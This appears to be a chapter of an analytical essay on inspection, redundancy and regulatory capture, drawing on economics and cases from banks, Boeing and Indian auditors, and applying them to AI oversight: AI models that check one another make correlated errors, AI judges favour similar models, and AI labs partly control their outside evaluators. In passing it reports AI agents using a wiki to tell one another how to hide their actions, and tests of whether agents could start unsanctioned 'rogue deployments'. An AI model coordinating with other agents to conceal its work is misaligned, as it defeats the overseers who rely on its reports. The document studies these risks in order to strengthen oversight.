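Sagan's remaining objection is that people who feel safer take bigger risks. If one inspector misses 40% of losses, three independent inspectors together miss 6.4%, so a bank could do six times as much risky lending and still have fewer undetected losses than it had with one inspector. But if the three share the blind spot shown in the table, they miss about 30%, and the bank will have more undetected losses than it had with one inspector once it increases that lending by more than about a third.

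All of this is consistent with Landau, who said that the duplicates must be independent. The disagreement is about how often organizations meet that condition. Two inspectors come close to independence if they use different evidence and do not know each other's findings, but not if they read the same file and each knows that the other has read it.

### Several authorities and one report

An AI developer may soon have to report the same incident to several American states, the federal government and regulators in Europe. If they all receive the same report, the duplication does not give them independent sources, so a developer that withholds an incident withholds it from all of them.

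Sending reports to several authorities is still useful if the likely failure is by an authority rather than the developer. One office may lack the expertise to see why a report matters, or may have political reasons to ignore it. But each may also assume that another is investigating, which is the problem Ting describes. It would help to name one authority that must investigate each incident, and to give the others the right to ask what it found. Each extra recipient also increases the risk that details of an unrepaired weakness will leak.

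Governments learn more from duplicate sources. Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents in a year, customers and other outsiders report 40, and ten are on both lists. The developer reported a quarter of the incidents that outsiders found. If that share is typical, about 240 incidents occurred. This estimate will be too high if outsiders mostly see incidents that the developer cannot, such as those inside a customer's network, and too low if both lists contain mainly the most conspicuous incidents. It is still more informative than the developer's count alone.

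Independent assessors can also miss the same things when the company that appoints them restricts what they examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the same week of the Hugging Face breach, so the second assessor could not make up for the limits on the first.

### AI models that check one another

Reading every AI agent's work takes too many people, so developers increasingly have one AI model assess another. Using models from different companies can offer the same benefit as using inspectors with different methods, but only if the models make different mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that language models' wrong answers were systematically correlated.

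Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another, run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the two answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

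In 60% of the Helm cases where two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer, so a principal who investigates only when the models' answers differ would miss the error. The rate was far higher for some pairs. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

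Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about two percentage points, while having both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy raised it by about 13. On the other leaderboard, a shared company added about seven points and higher accuracy about five. Choosing a checker from another company is therefore worthwhile, but it may not add much independence if both models are very good.

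Shared errors also distort grading. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the model it is grading answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. The judge marks an answer as correct when it matches its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts nine wrong answers along with the 55 right ones. It also rejects five right answers to questions it got wrong itself, so the weaker model scores 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that real judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

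Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by pure chance, so high agreement between good models proves little. The usual correction is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

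If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Researchers had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

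These results are a serious warning, but they don't show how often two models would miss the same concealed failure. Both papers rely mainly on multiple-choice tests of models that are now well behind the best. Checking an AI agent's report against its log differs from answering an exam question and may be much easier. The reported trend suggests that newer models share more of their mistakes, but that would need to be measured.

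Another experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to ordinary work. They simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20 without an interview, but about 20% were. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable, which would explain part of the agreement between the models' rankings. But an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low would have gained little from applying to 20 firms instead of five.

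Copies of one model are the extreme case because they share all their training, and they may also communicate. OpenAI's agents used the German wiki to tell one another how to hide what they were doing. An operator who wants a second opinion needs a checker with different weaknesses and no contact with the agent it checks. An ordinary program that lists deleted files may be a better second inspector than another language model, for the same reason that telephoning customers was better than rereading the ledgers.

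### The Chancellor Trap

The AI models discussed so far check work, but many others choose which documents to show officials and draft replies for them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that such a system can weaken its user's authority without disobeying an order, because it determines which questions reach the user, who still has the right to decide them.

Niu draws the argument from three episodes in imperial China:

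- In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, others kept quiet, and he later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. Niu compares this to training that rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear.
- Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent messages gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The modern counterpart is software that searches an archive and passes on only the few documents it ranks highest.
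- Under the Ming dynasty, grand secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject it, but approving it was far less work. AI systems now write such drafts for officials.

The comparison with the Ming drafts is the most persuasive because it doesn't assume bad intentions. Suppose an official receives 200 AI drafts a day and spends two minutes on each. Checking one properly against the files takes 20 minutes, so she could check only 20 in the same time. If she signs the rest because they look fine, the system in practice decides nine cases out of ten.

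The other two comparisons are weaker. The Second Emperor of Qin could see the deer himself and laughed at the mistake of his chancellor, Zhao Gao. Some officials agreed with the emperor, and Zhao Gao silenced the court only afterwards, by having them prosecuted. The Tang eunuchs controlled the post and also came to command the palace armies. An AI search tool cannot prosecute anyone or command troops, and an official can switch it off. Even the Ming drafters were less secure than Niu suggests. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, left many documents unanswered for years when he disagreed with his officials, and the grand secretaries could not govern without him.

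Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu reads this as consistent with governments absorbing failures before the public sees them, but the count of recorded failures can't distinguish this from capable governments having fewer failures. Niu presents this comparison as a limited check of the idea's plausibility. It also covers only failures that became public, whereas the main claim is about whether an official still makes the decisions. A more direct test would be to plant errors in AI drafts and count how many the officials catch.

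Niu cites two modern cases that are more useful than the ancient ones. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag suspicious childcare benefit claims. Case officers could overrule it in theory, but Niu says that in practice they could not overcome the presumption of guilt it created. The algorithm was only partly to blame, because the authority also applied the law so harshly that families could lose the whole benefit over small mistakes.

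The other case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and wrote a brief citing precedents it had invented. He could have checked them but did not. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases, could not find them and told the court. They had a reason to distrust the brief, and they could search the law reports themselves. An official who signs an AI draft usually has no opponent who will check it.

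## Supervisors who side with those they supervise

A second inspector helps little if the branch has captured both. People suspect capture after almost every bank failure or industrial accident, but it is hard to prove, and the remedy depends on how the capture happened.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition can be applied to an inspector inside a company by replacing the public's interest with the principal's. They treat capture as a matter of degree. A weakly captured regulator does less good than it could, but the public is still better off with it than without it. When capture is strong, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new regulator.

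Capture can happen by several routes:

- Bribes: the subordinate pays the supervisor, in money or favours, to suppress a finding.
- Fees: the subordinate chooses and pays the supervisor, who loses business by being strict.
- Future jobs: the supervisor hopes to work for a company he inspects.
- Dependence on information: the supervisor learns most of what it knows from the subordinate and has to stay on good terms to keep learning it.
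- Shared outlook: after years of contact, the supervisor thinks as the subordinate does and may not notice.

Threats, such as a lawsuit or a complaint to a politician, can work as well as bribes. A ban on gifts stops some bribes but does nothing about an inspector who honestly believes what the manager tells her. *A Theory of Soft Capture* calls the evidence for bribery and "revolving doors" (the movement of staff between regulators and companies) scarce and inconclusive, and instead explains capture by the flow of information. If an inspector needs ten days to rebuild a branch's accounts but one day to read the manager's own analysis, she may pass on the manager's version even if no one has offered her anything.

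### What a charge of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging regulatory capture for three things. The first is an account of the public interest specific enough to be shown wrong. The second is evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a company had a motive is not enough, nor is showing that it benefited, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

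People have used evidence of regulatory capture loosely. In 1892, for example, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He predicted that the commission would adopt the railroads' views as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

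The three requirements are most useful when a supervisor is lenient because the rule is bad. Suppose head office requires three signatures on every loan, however small, and the third signature delays customers without preventing any losses. An inspector sees managers skipping it and does not report them. The managers benefit, they had a motive, and she has disobeyed her instructions. But this is not capture, because head office wants sound loans and satisfied customers, and her leniency harms neither. It would not be capture even if the managers had begged her not to report them.

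Now suppose the third signature does prevent losses, and the supervisor misses violations because she has 40 branches to visit. Head office is worse off, but the managers did not cause this, so she is overworked rather than captured. The case that she is captured looks much stronger if she reports missing signatures everywhere except at three branches whose managers take her fishing.

The French sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in a Paris accounting office and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, and managers could learn little from them. Crozier thought that common sense, and even the general interest, often led a supervisor to falsify information so that his group could get adequate results. Such a supervisor may be right that a rule is bad, but by hiding the violations he keeps the principal from finding out. An inspector who tells head office which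 rule she has stopped enforcing, and why, deserves much less suspicion.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. Capture through a shared outlook is especially hard to prove, because the outlook may have developed without anyone intending it. Capture also has no accepted unit of measurement. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether a single weakened rule or skipped inspection would count. A principal can avoid some of these difficulties because it can change how it chooses and pays its inspectors without first proving that any of them were captured.

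### What an honest report costs

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, revised and published 1986) added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and subordinate. In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal cannot make the worker's pay depend on the pieces' true quality, so a production engineer checks a sample and reports how many are faulty.

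Hiring an engineer to report a worker's faulty pieces works well if the principal can see every payment in the organization. The engineer gets a fixed wage whatever he reports, so he has no reason to lie, and the worker's pay can depend on the report. This works less well when the worker can secretly do the engineer favours. A worker who loses money for each faulty piece will give up part of that money to have the number understated, and the engineer's fixed wage gives him no reason to refuse. If the engineer can always understate the number and the principal sees only delivery, no contract can make the engineer report truthfully, and the principal would do better not to hire him.

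A later version is less bleak because the supervisor sometimes finds proof, which he can hide but not forge. The Nobel Prize committee's (2014) survey of Tirole's work describes this version, which he developed with Jean-Jacques Laffont. Suppose a government pays a contractor 100 to build a bridge. The work costs 100 on soft ground and 90 on firm ground. Only the contractor knows whether the ground is soft or firm, unless the government's inspector finds proof. If the inspector reports proof that the ground is firm, the government pays 90. A contractor on soft ground is glad for the inspector to report what he finds, but one on firm ground gains 10 if the inspector hides the proof.

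Some of that gain is lost in any side deal. Tirole expected most hidden favours to be something other than money, and a favour that costs the contractor 10 may be worth less than that to the inspector. They cannot go to court if one of them breaks the deal, and both risk discovery. Write *G* for the contractor's gain and *k* for the share lost. The contractor can make silence worth at most (1 − *k*) × *G* to the inspector, so the government's reward for disclosure, *R*, must satisfy

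*R* ≥ (1 − *k*) × *G*.

If the contractor stands to gain 10 and 20% is lost in a deal, the reward must be at least 8. The government then pays 90 for the bridge and 8 to the inspector, saving 2. It would save 10 if it could rely on an honest inspector with a fixed wage. The threat of a deal therefore removes most of the inspector's value, even though no deal takes place. However, the reward depends on the contractor's gain, not on the harm to the public. If the inspector's proof concerned a weak pier that might kill people, a reward of 8 would be small compared with the harm it could prevent.

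The government can pay a smaller reward if it makes side deals less efficient. If 60% of a favour's value were lost, a reward of 4 would be enough. Tirole argued that long relationships help people keep such bargains, and he thought this explained why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, found that the loss in a side deal also depends on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervision.

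*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) recommends another remedy, which is to give the subordinate less to hide. The government could examine the bills afterwards and let the contractor keep only half of any saving below 100. A contractor on firm ground then gains 5 from the inspector's silence, and the reward falls from 8 to 4. But contractors will also try less hard to save, because they keep only half of what they save. A contract that looks too soft on waste may therefore be a sensible defence against corrupt inspectors.

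Heavier punishment can make matters worse because, as Kofman and Lawarree (1993) showed in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, it raises the bribe a manager is willing to pay. If the contractor would also lose future work worth 40 if exposed, silence is worth 50 to him, and the reward has to rise to 40. The government gets nothing from the lost work to help pay for the reward.

Promising an inspector a reward for evidence costs the government little when the promise changes behaviour. No reward can change how firm the ground is, so the government has to pay every time an inspector proves it. If the inspector were instead looking for proof that the contractor had been lazy, the promised reward could persuade the contractor to work, and there would be little to report. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) found that the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's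 costs when the supervisor has hard evidence about effort.

All this assumes that the inspector looks for proof. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to suppress findings from a deal, made beforehand, not to look. Suppose looking costs the inspector 1 and finds proof with probability *p*. If the reward for proof is *R*, he expects *pR* − 1 from looking, and the contractor can offer him up to 8*p* not to look. The reward therefore has to be at least 8 + 1/*p*, which is about 9 if *p* is 0.9 and 13 if *p* is 0.2. Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the principal can ignore deals not to look if looking costs little and is likely to produce information.

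Rewarding an inspector for disclosure is dangerous if he can invent evidence. He may then accuse honest contractors, or take money from them in exchange for not accusing them.

### When to pay for a second auditor

Many supervisors would refuse a bribe without any reward, but the principal can't tell which ones. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that the principal therefore has to reward honest and dishonest supervisors alike. Suppose inspectors find proof of firm ground on 20 contracts, and one inspector in ten would hide it for a favour. Rewarding all 20 disclosures costs 160 but prevents only two from being hidden, which together are worth 20. The government would do better to tolerate some corruption, unless hiding the proof did much more harm or the corruption encouraged more contractors to cheat.

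In 1993, Kofman and Lawarrée studied the alternative of using a second auditor. In their model, internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best contract may involve sending in the external auditors at random.

Suppose the government has 100 bridge contracts and sends outside engineers, who always find the truth, to some of the sites where its own inspector has reported nothing. An inspector whom they catch hiding proof loses a job worth 20 to him. If they visit 29% of these sites, the contractor has only a 71% chance of keeping his 10, so he can offer the inspector at most about 5.7. The inspector's expected loss from a visit is about 5.8, so he reports honestly without a reward. If each visit costs 3, the best choice depends on how often there is something to hide:

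| Contracts on which the inspector finds proof | Cost of rewards of 8 | Cost of outside visits to 29% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 83 |
| 10 | 80 | 78 |
| 20 | 160 | 70 |

Rewarding supervisors for reporting proof costs less than outside visits when proof is rare, but more when it is common. The model also depends on Kofman and Lawarrée's assumption that the outsiders are honest. An auditor from another firm is not really independent if the contractor chooses and pays him.

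### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories had to have their pollution audited each year, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. According to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. According to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when 59% did, which means they failed to report at least 52 of every 59 violations.

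The cluster of readings just under the limit is strong evidence against carelessness. A badly calibrated instrument produces errors on both sides of the limit, but an auditor who makes up a figure will choose one that passes.

Over two years the researchers and the state pollution regulator tried a different system on a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, so that no plant could reward a lenient auditor. Engineers revisited some plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

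Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some of them were also working under the old system elsewhere at the time and kept misreporting there, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that now received true readings.

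The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the checks together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A principal who can afford only one of them would have to guess. It also gives only indirect evidence on Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, since nobody recorded plants asking for false readings. They may not have had to ask, because every auditor knew who would choose next year's auditor. (An AI company that selects and pays its own evaluators puts them in a similar position.)

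The regulator wanted to know the truth, which must have helped. It approved the changes, and its staff were part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### How nurses got their absences excused

Seva Mandir, the charity that had run the schools in the Indian district of Udaipur where cameras recorded teachers' attendance, tried something similar with government nurses. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how the charity used time-stamping machines to record whether nurses were at their health centres on certain days. The local government agreed to punish the nurses with the worst attendance.

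At first the scheme worked very well, which shows that the nurses cared about losing pay. But after a few months the local health administration excused more and more absences as "exempt days", when a nurse supposedly had a meeting or other duties elsewhere. Eighteen months after it started, the scheme had no effect.

The charity's records stayed accurate throughout. The administration didn't need to falsify them because it could decide which absences to excuse. If a nurse missed ten of 20 monitored days and her superior excused eight, her official record showed two absences. A principal who looked only at unexcused absences would have thought the scheme was succeeding, so the principal should have counted excused absences too.

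It is less clear whether the nurses had captured the administration. Their superiors may have done them favours, disliked a scheme that outsiders ran, or thought the penalties unfair to people with a hard job. Some of the exemptions were no doubt genuine. The teachers' case differs mainly in who controlled the pay. Seva Mandir employed the teachers itself and based their pay on the photographs, so no official in between could excuse them.

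### The same banks under two supervisors

Leniency is easier to measure when different supervisors examine the same subordinate. Many state-chartered American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a schedule the banks do not choose. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks under the same rules.

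Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who reversed part of this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge. The loans themselves are unlikely to have worsened each time federal examiners took over, so stricter supervision seems to have made banks report more honestly.

The leniency was probably harmful. Where state regulators were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed, and banks repaid less of the government aid they had received. This comes close to meeting the first two of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. But the researchers found no support for the idea that self-interest, including the hope of a job at a bank, explained the leniency. They attributed it instead to state examiners giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent,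 having fewer resources.

A state examiner who spares a weak bank because it lends to local farms may be serving the state's government faithfully while failing the federal one, which insures the deposits. Calling him captured would obscure that he has two principals who want different things. A principal can find lenient supervisors by rotating them, but it has to find out why they are lenient before choosing a remedy. Raising their pay or banning them from bank jobs would do little to make examiners stricter if they mainly worry about local employment.

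### Soviet family circles

Soviet citizens used the term "family circle" for a group of officials who covered for one another. In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), Joseph Berliner used interviews with people who had left the country to describe how these circles worked. A factory's chief accountant had a duty to report the director's violations to higher authorities, and the local party secretary was also responsible for watching the director. But both did well when the factory met its plan and shared the blame when it didn't. If the director had to break rules to meet the plan, they had good reason to help him hide it.

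Moscow had tied the supervisors' success to the figures they were checking, so they lost by reporting honestly, and no one needed to bribe them. It is as if the inspector in the bridge example had shared in the contractor's 10 from the start.

Stalin complained to the party's Central Committee about family circles in March 1937. He gave the example of Levon Mirzoyan, who had brought 30 or 40 of his own people from Azerbaijan and the Urals when he took over Kazakhstan. Stalin thought that such a following made an official partly independent of Moscow. Mirzoyan's case qualifies Tirole's point about rotating civil servants, because rotation breaks up a coalition only if its members move separately. The police arrested Mirzoyan in 1938 and shot him the following year. Terror did not end the practice, and the officials who covered up the Riazan meat figures two decades later were another such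 circle.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers choose some of their own employees to approve designs on its behalf. During the development of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a program that pushed the nose down. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents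 said they had felt undue pressure in their work for the FAA.

The committee also based its case for capture on accounts from FAA engineers, who described occasions when their managers overruled them on safety questions after Boeing objected. Those occasions fit Carpenter and Moss's requirements fairly well, since Boeing acted deliberately and the decisions moved in its favour, although the engineers may sometimes have been wrong.

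The failure over MCAS was partly due to deception rather than to the FAA siding with Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the program worked. But the FAA was easier to deceive because it depended heavily on Boeing for information, and that dependence can also lead a supervisor to trust a company too much.

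The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do all the work itself. Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people companies choose to act on the agency's behalf. The companies still pay these people and control their careers.

### Examiners who live with the bank

American regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks year-round. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report, which drew on interviews with the Bank's staff, described examiners who deferred to the banks and were less aggressive in following up problems. Employees were afraid to contradict their superiors and tended to water down their findings until everyone agreed.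 One employee said he saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

The interviews are good evidence about the mood inside the New York Fed, because its own staff had little reason to invent such criticism. The interviews are weaker evidence of capture. Beim described a habit of deference, which the banks may not have deliberately created. Many of the problems, such as fear of the boss, would also have weakened an organization that had no contact with banks.

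Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded meetings there. The recordings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014, included colleagues discussing how gently to raise a concern with the bank. She said her superiors had fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

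Wells Fargo also had resident examiners, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. According to the OCC's 2017 review of its own work, the examiners learned in 2010, six years before the scandal, of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive plans. The examiner in charge asked the head of the Community Bank, who had much to lose from an honest answer, why there were so many. She said that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The examiners did not check her answer, and the review found no evidence that they had pressed the bank to look into the cause.

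Moving examiners to another bank every few years is the usual remedy for too much familiarity, but a newcomer has to learn how the bank works. Suppose an examiner finds 40% of a bank's problems in her first year, 55% in her second and 60% after that. Suppose also that she reports fewer of the problems she finds as she grows closer to the staff:

| Year at the bank | Problems she finds | Share of these that she reports | Problems that reach the regulator | Average so far |
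|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 55% | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 45% |
| 4 | 60% | 65% | 39% | 44% |
| 5 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 41% |

On these figures the regulator should move her after three years. A longer stay would make sense if the bank were more complicated, and a shorter one if it were friendlier. The regulator also has to decide whether to replace the whole team at once. If it replaces one examiner at a time, the newcomers learn about the bank from their colleagues, but may also pick up their deference to it.

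## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, with access to staff, internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A bank can't choose its examiners, edit their findings or send them away, but the AI companies kept some of these powers. How much the public can rely on an evaluator therefore depends on the terms of its agreement with the company.

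### The agreements of 2026

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has worked under more of these agreements than anyone else. In February and March it ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to test whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

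After that summer's incidents, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Six METR staff had company hardware, office space and internal access at Anthropic by 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

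On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models.

| Work | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies, February–March | The most capable internal models with their written reasoning, and information about their use and monitoring | An industry report without approval; companies could redact non-public facts or leave silently |
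| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, August–October | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and staff interviews | Its main conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
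| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Findings without a veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
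| METR at OpenAI, from November | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports to follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

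OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study different questions, so if Apollo misses something in its area, METR is unlikely to find it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### Who chooses and who pays

In each of these arrangements, an evaluator needed the company's agreement to start work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often also approve the individual members of a team. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Suppose one of four competent evaluators is lenient. A company that wants leniency and knows which evaluator is lenient will choose that one every time, whereas a lottery would choose it a quarter of the time.

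The companies have a reason not to choose the most lenient evaluator, because a good report from an unknown firm would persuade nobody. The reputations of METR, Apollo and Transluce are useful to OpenAI partly because critics respect them. The need for a credible evaluator restrains a company only while critics pay attention, and it does little to restrain which evaluators the company excludes.

Fees are less of a problem for METR than they were for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. METR says in *Featured Research* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. Companies do give it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. METR could buy the tokens itself, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. An evaluator whose standing depends on that access has something to lose by offending a developer,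 even if it charges no fee.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. That rule could be awkward to apply to Faculty, because its parent company, Accenture, has been Anthropic's business partner since at least December 2025, when the two announced a joint group to help companies adopt Claude. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell. The rule exists to prevent this sort of connection, though the connection doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient.

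Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, which seems right, since Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count a firm that helps build a system as an independent inspector of it.

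### Who can end the work

In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw without outsiders finding out if it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four companies, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left. Suppose every company has a 30% chance of a bad result, and half of those with a bad result leave. About 18% of the remaining companies will then have a bad result (15 out of 85), and the industry will look safer than it is.

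Silent exit also keeps readers from inferring anything from a company's absence because, as in Dye's model, they can't tell a company that had bad news from one that was never in a position to report any. METR could easily fix this by announcing the participants before it starts. Fewer companies might then agree to join, which is presumably why METR allowed silent exit.

OpenAI's agreements are public, so an abrupt end to one of them would attract notice. Pressure is more likely to come from decisions about renewal. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks, with broader access. METR's second assessment at OpenAI still depends on agreement about its scope. If further work is worth 100 to an evaluator, and a harsh report would lower the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%, the expected value of that work falls from 90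 to 60. This incentive works the same way as the hope of a future job, and refusing fees does not remove it.

METR is unusually frank about such pressure. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the pilot's design and its own judgement calls. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Readers can't see the claims METR dropped, and METR judged their relevance while hoping that the companies would invite it back, though any careful author would drop a claim that was neither defensible nor relevant.

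### What the evaluators see

More access makes an evaluator less dependent on what managers choose to say, provided the evaluator has time to use it. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach started with two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An evaluator in that position may miss information that managers left out, even when it is in files the evaluator has permission to read.

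On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to this. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This helps, but encouragement alone does not protect an employee whose information embarrasses the company.

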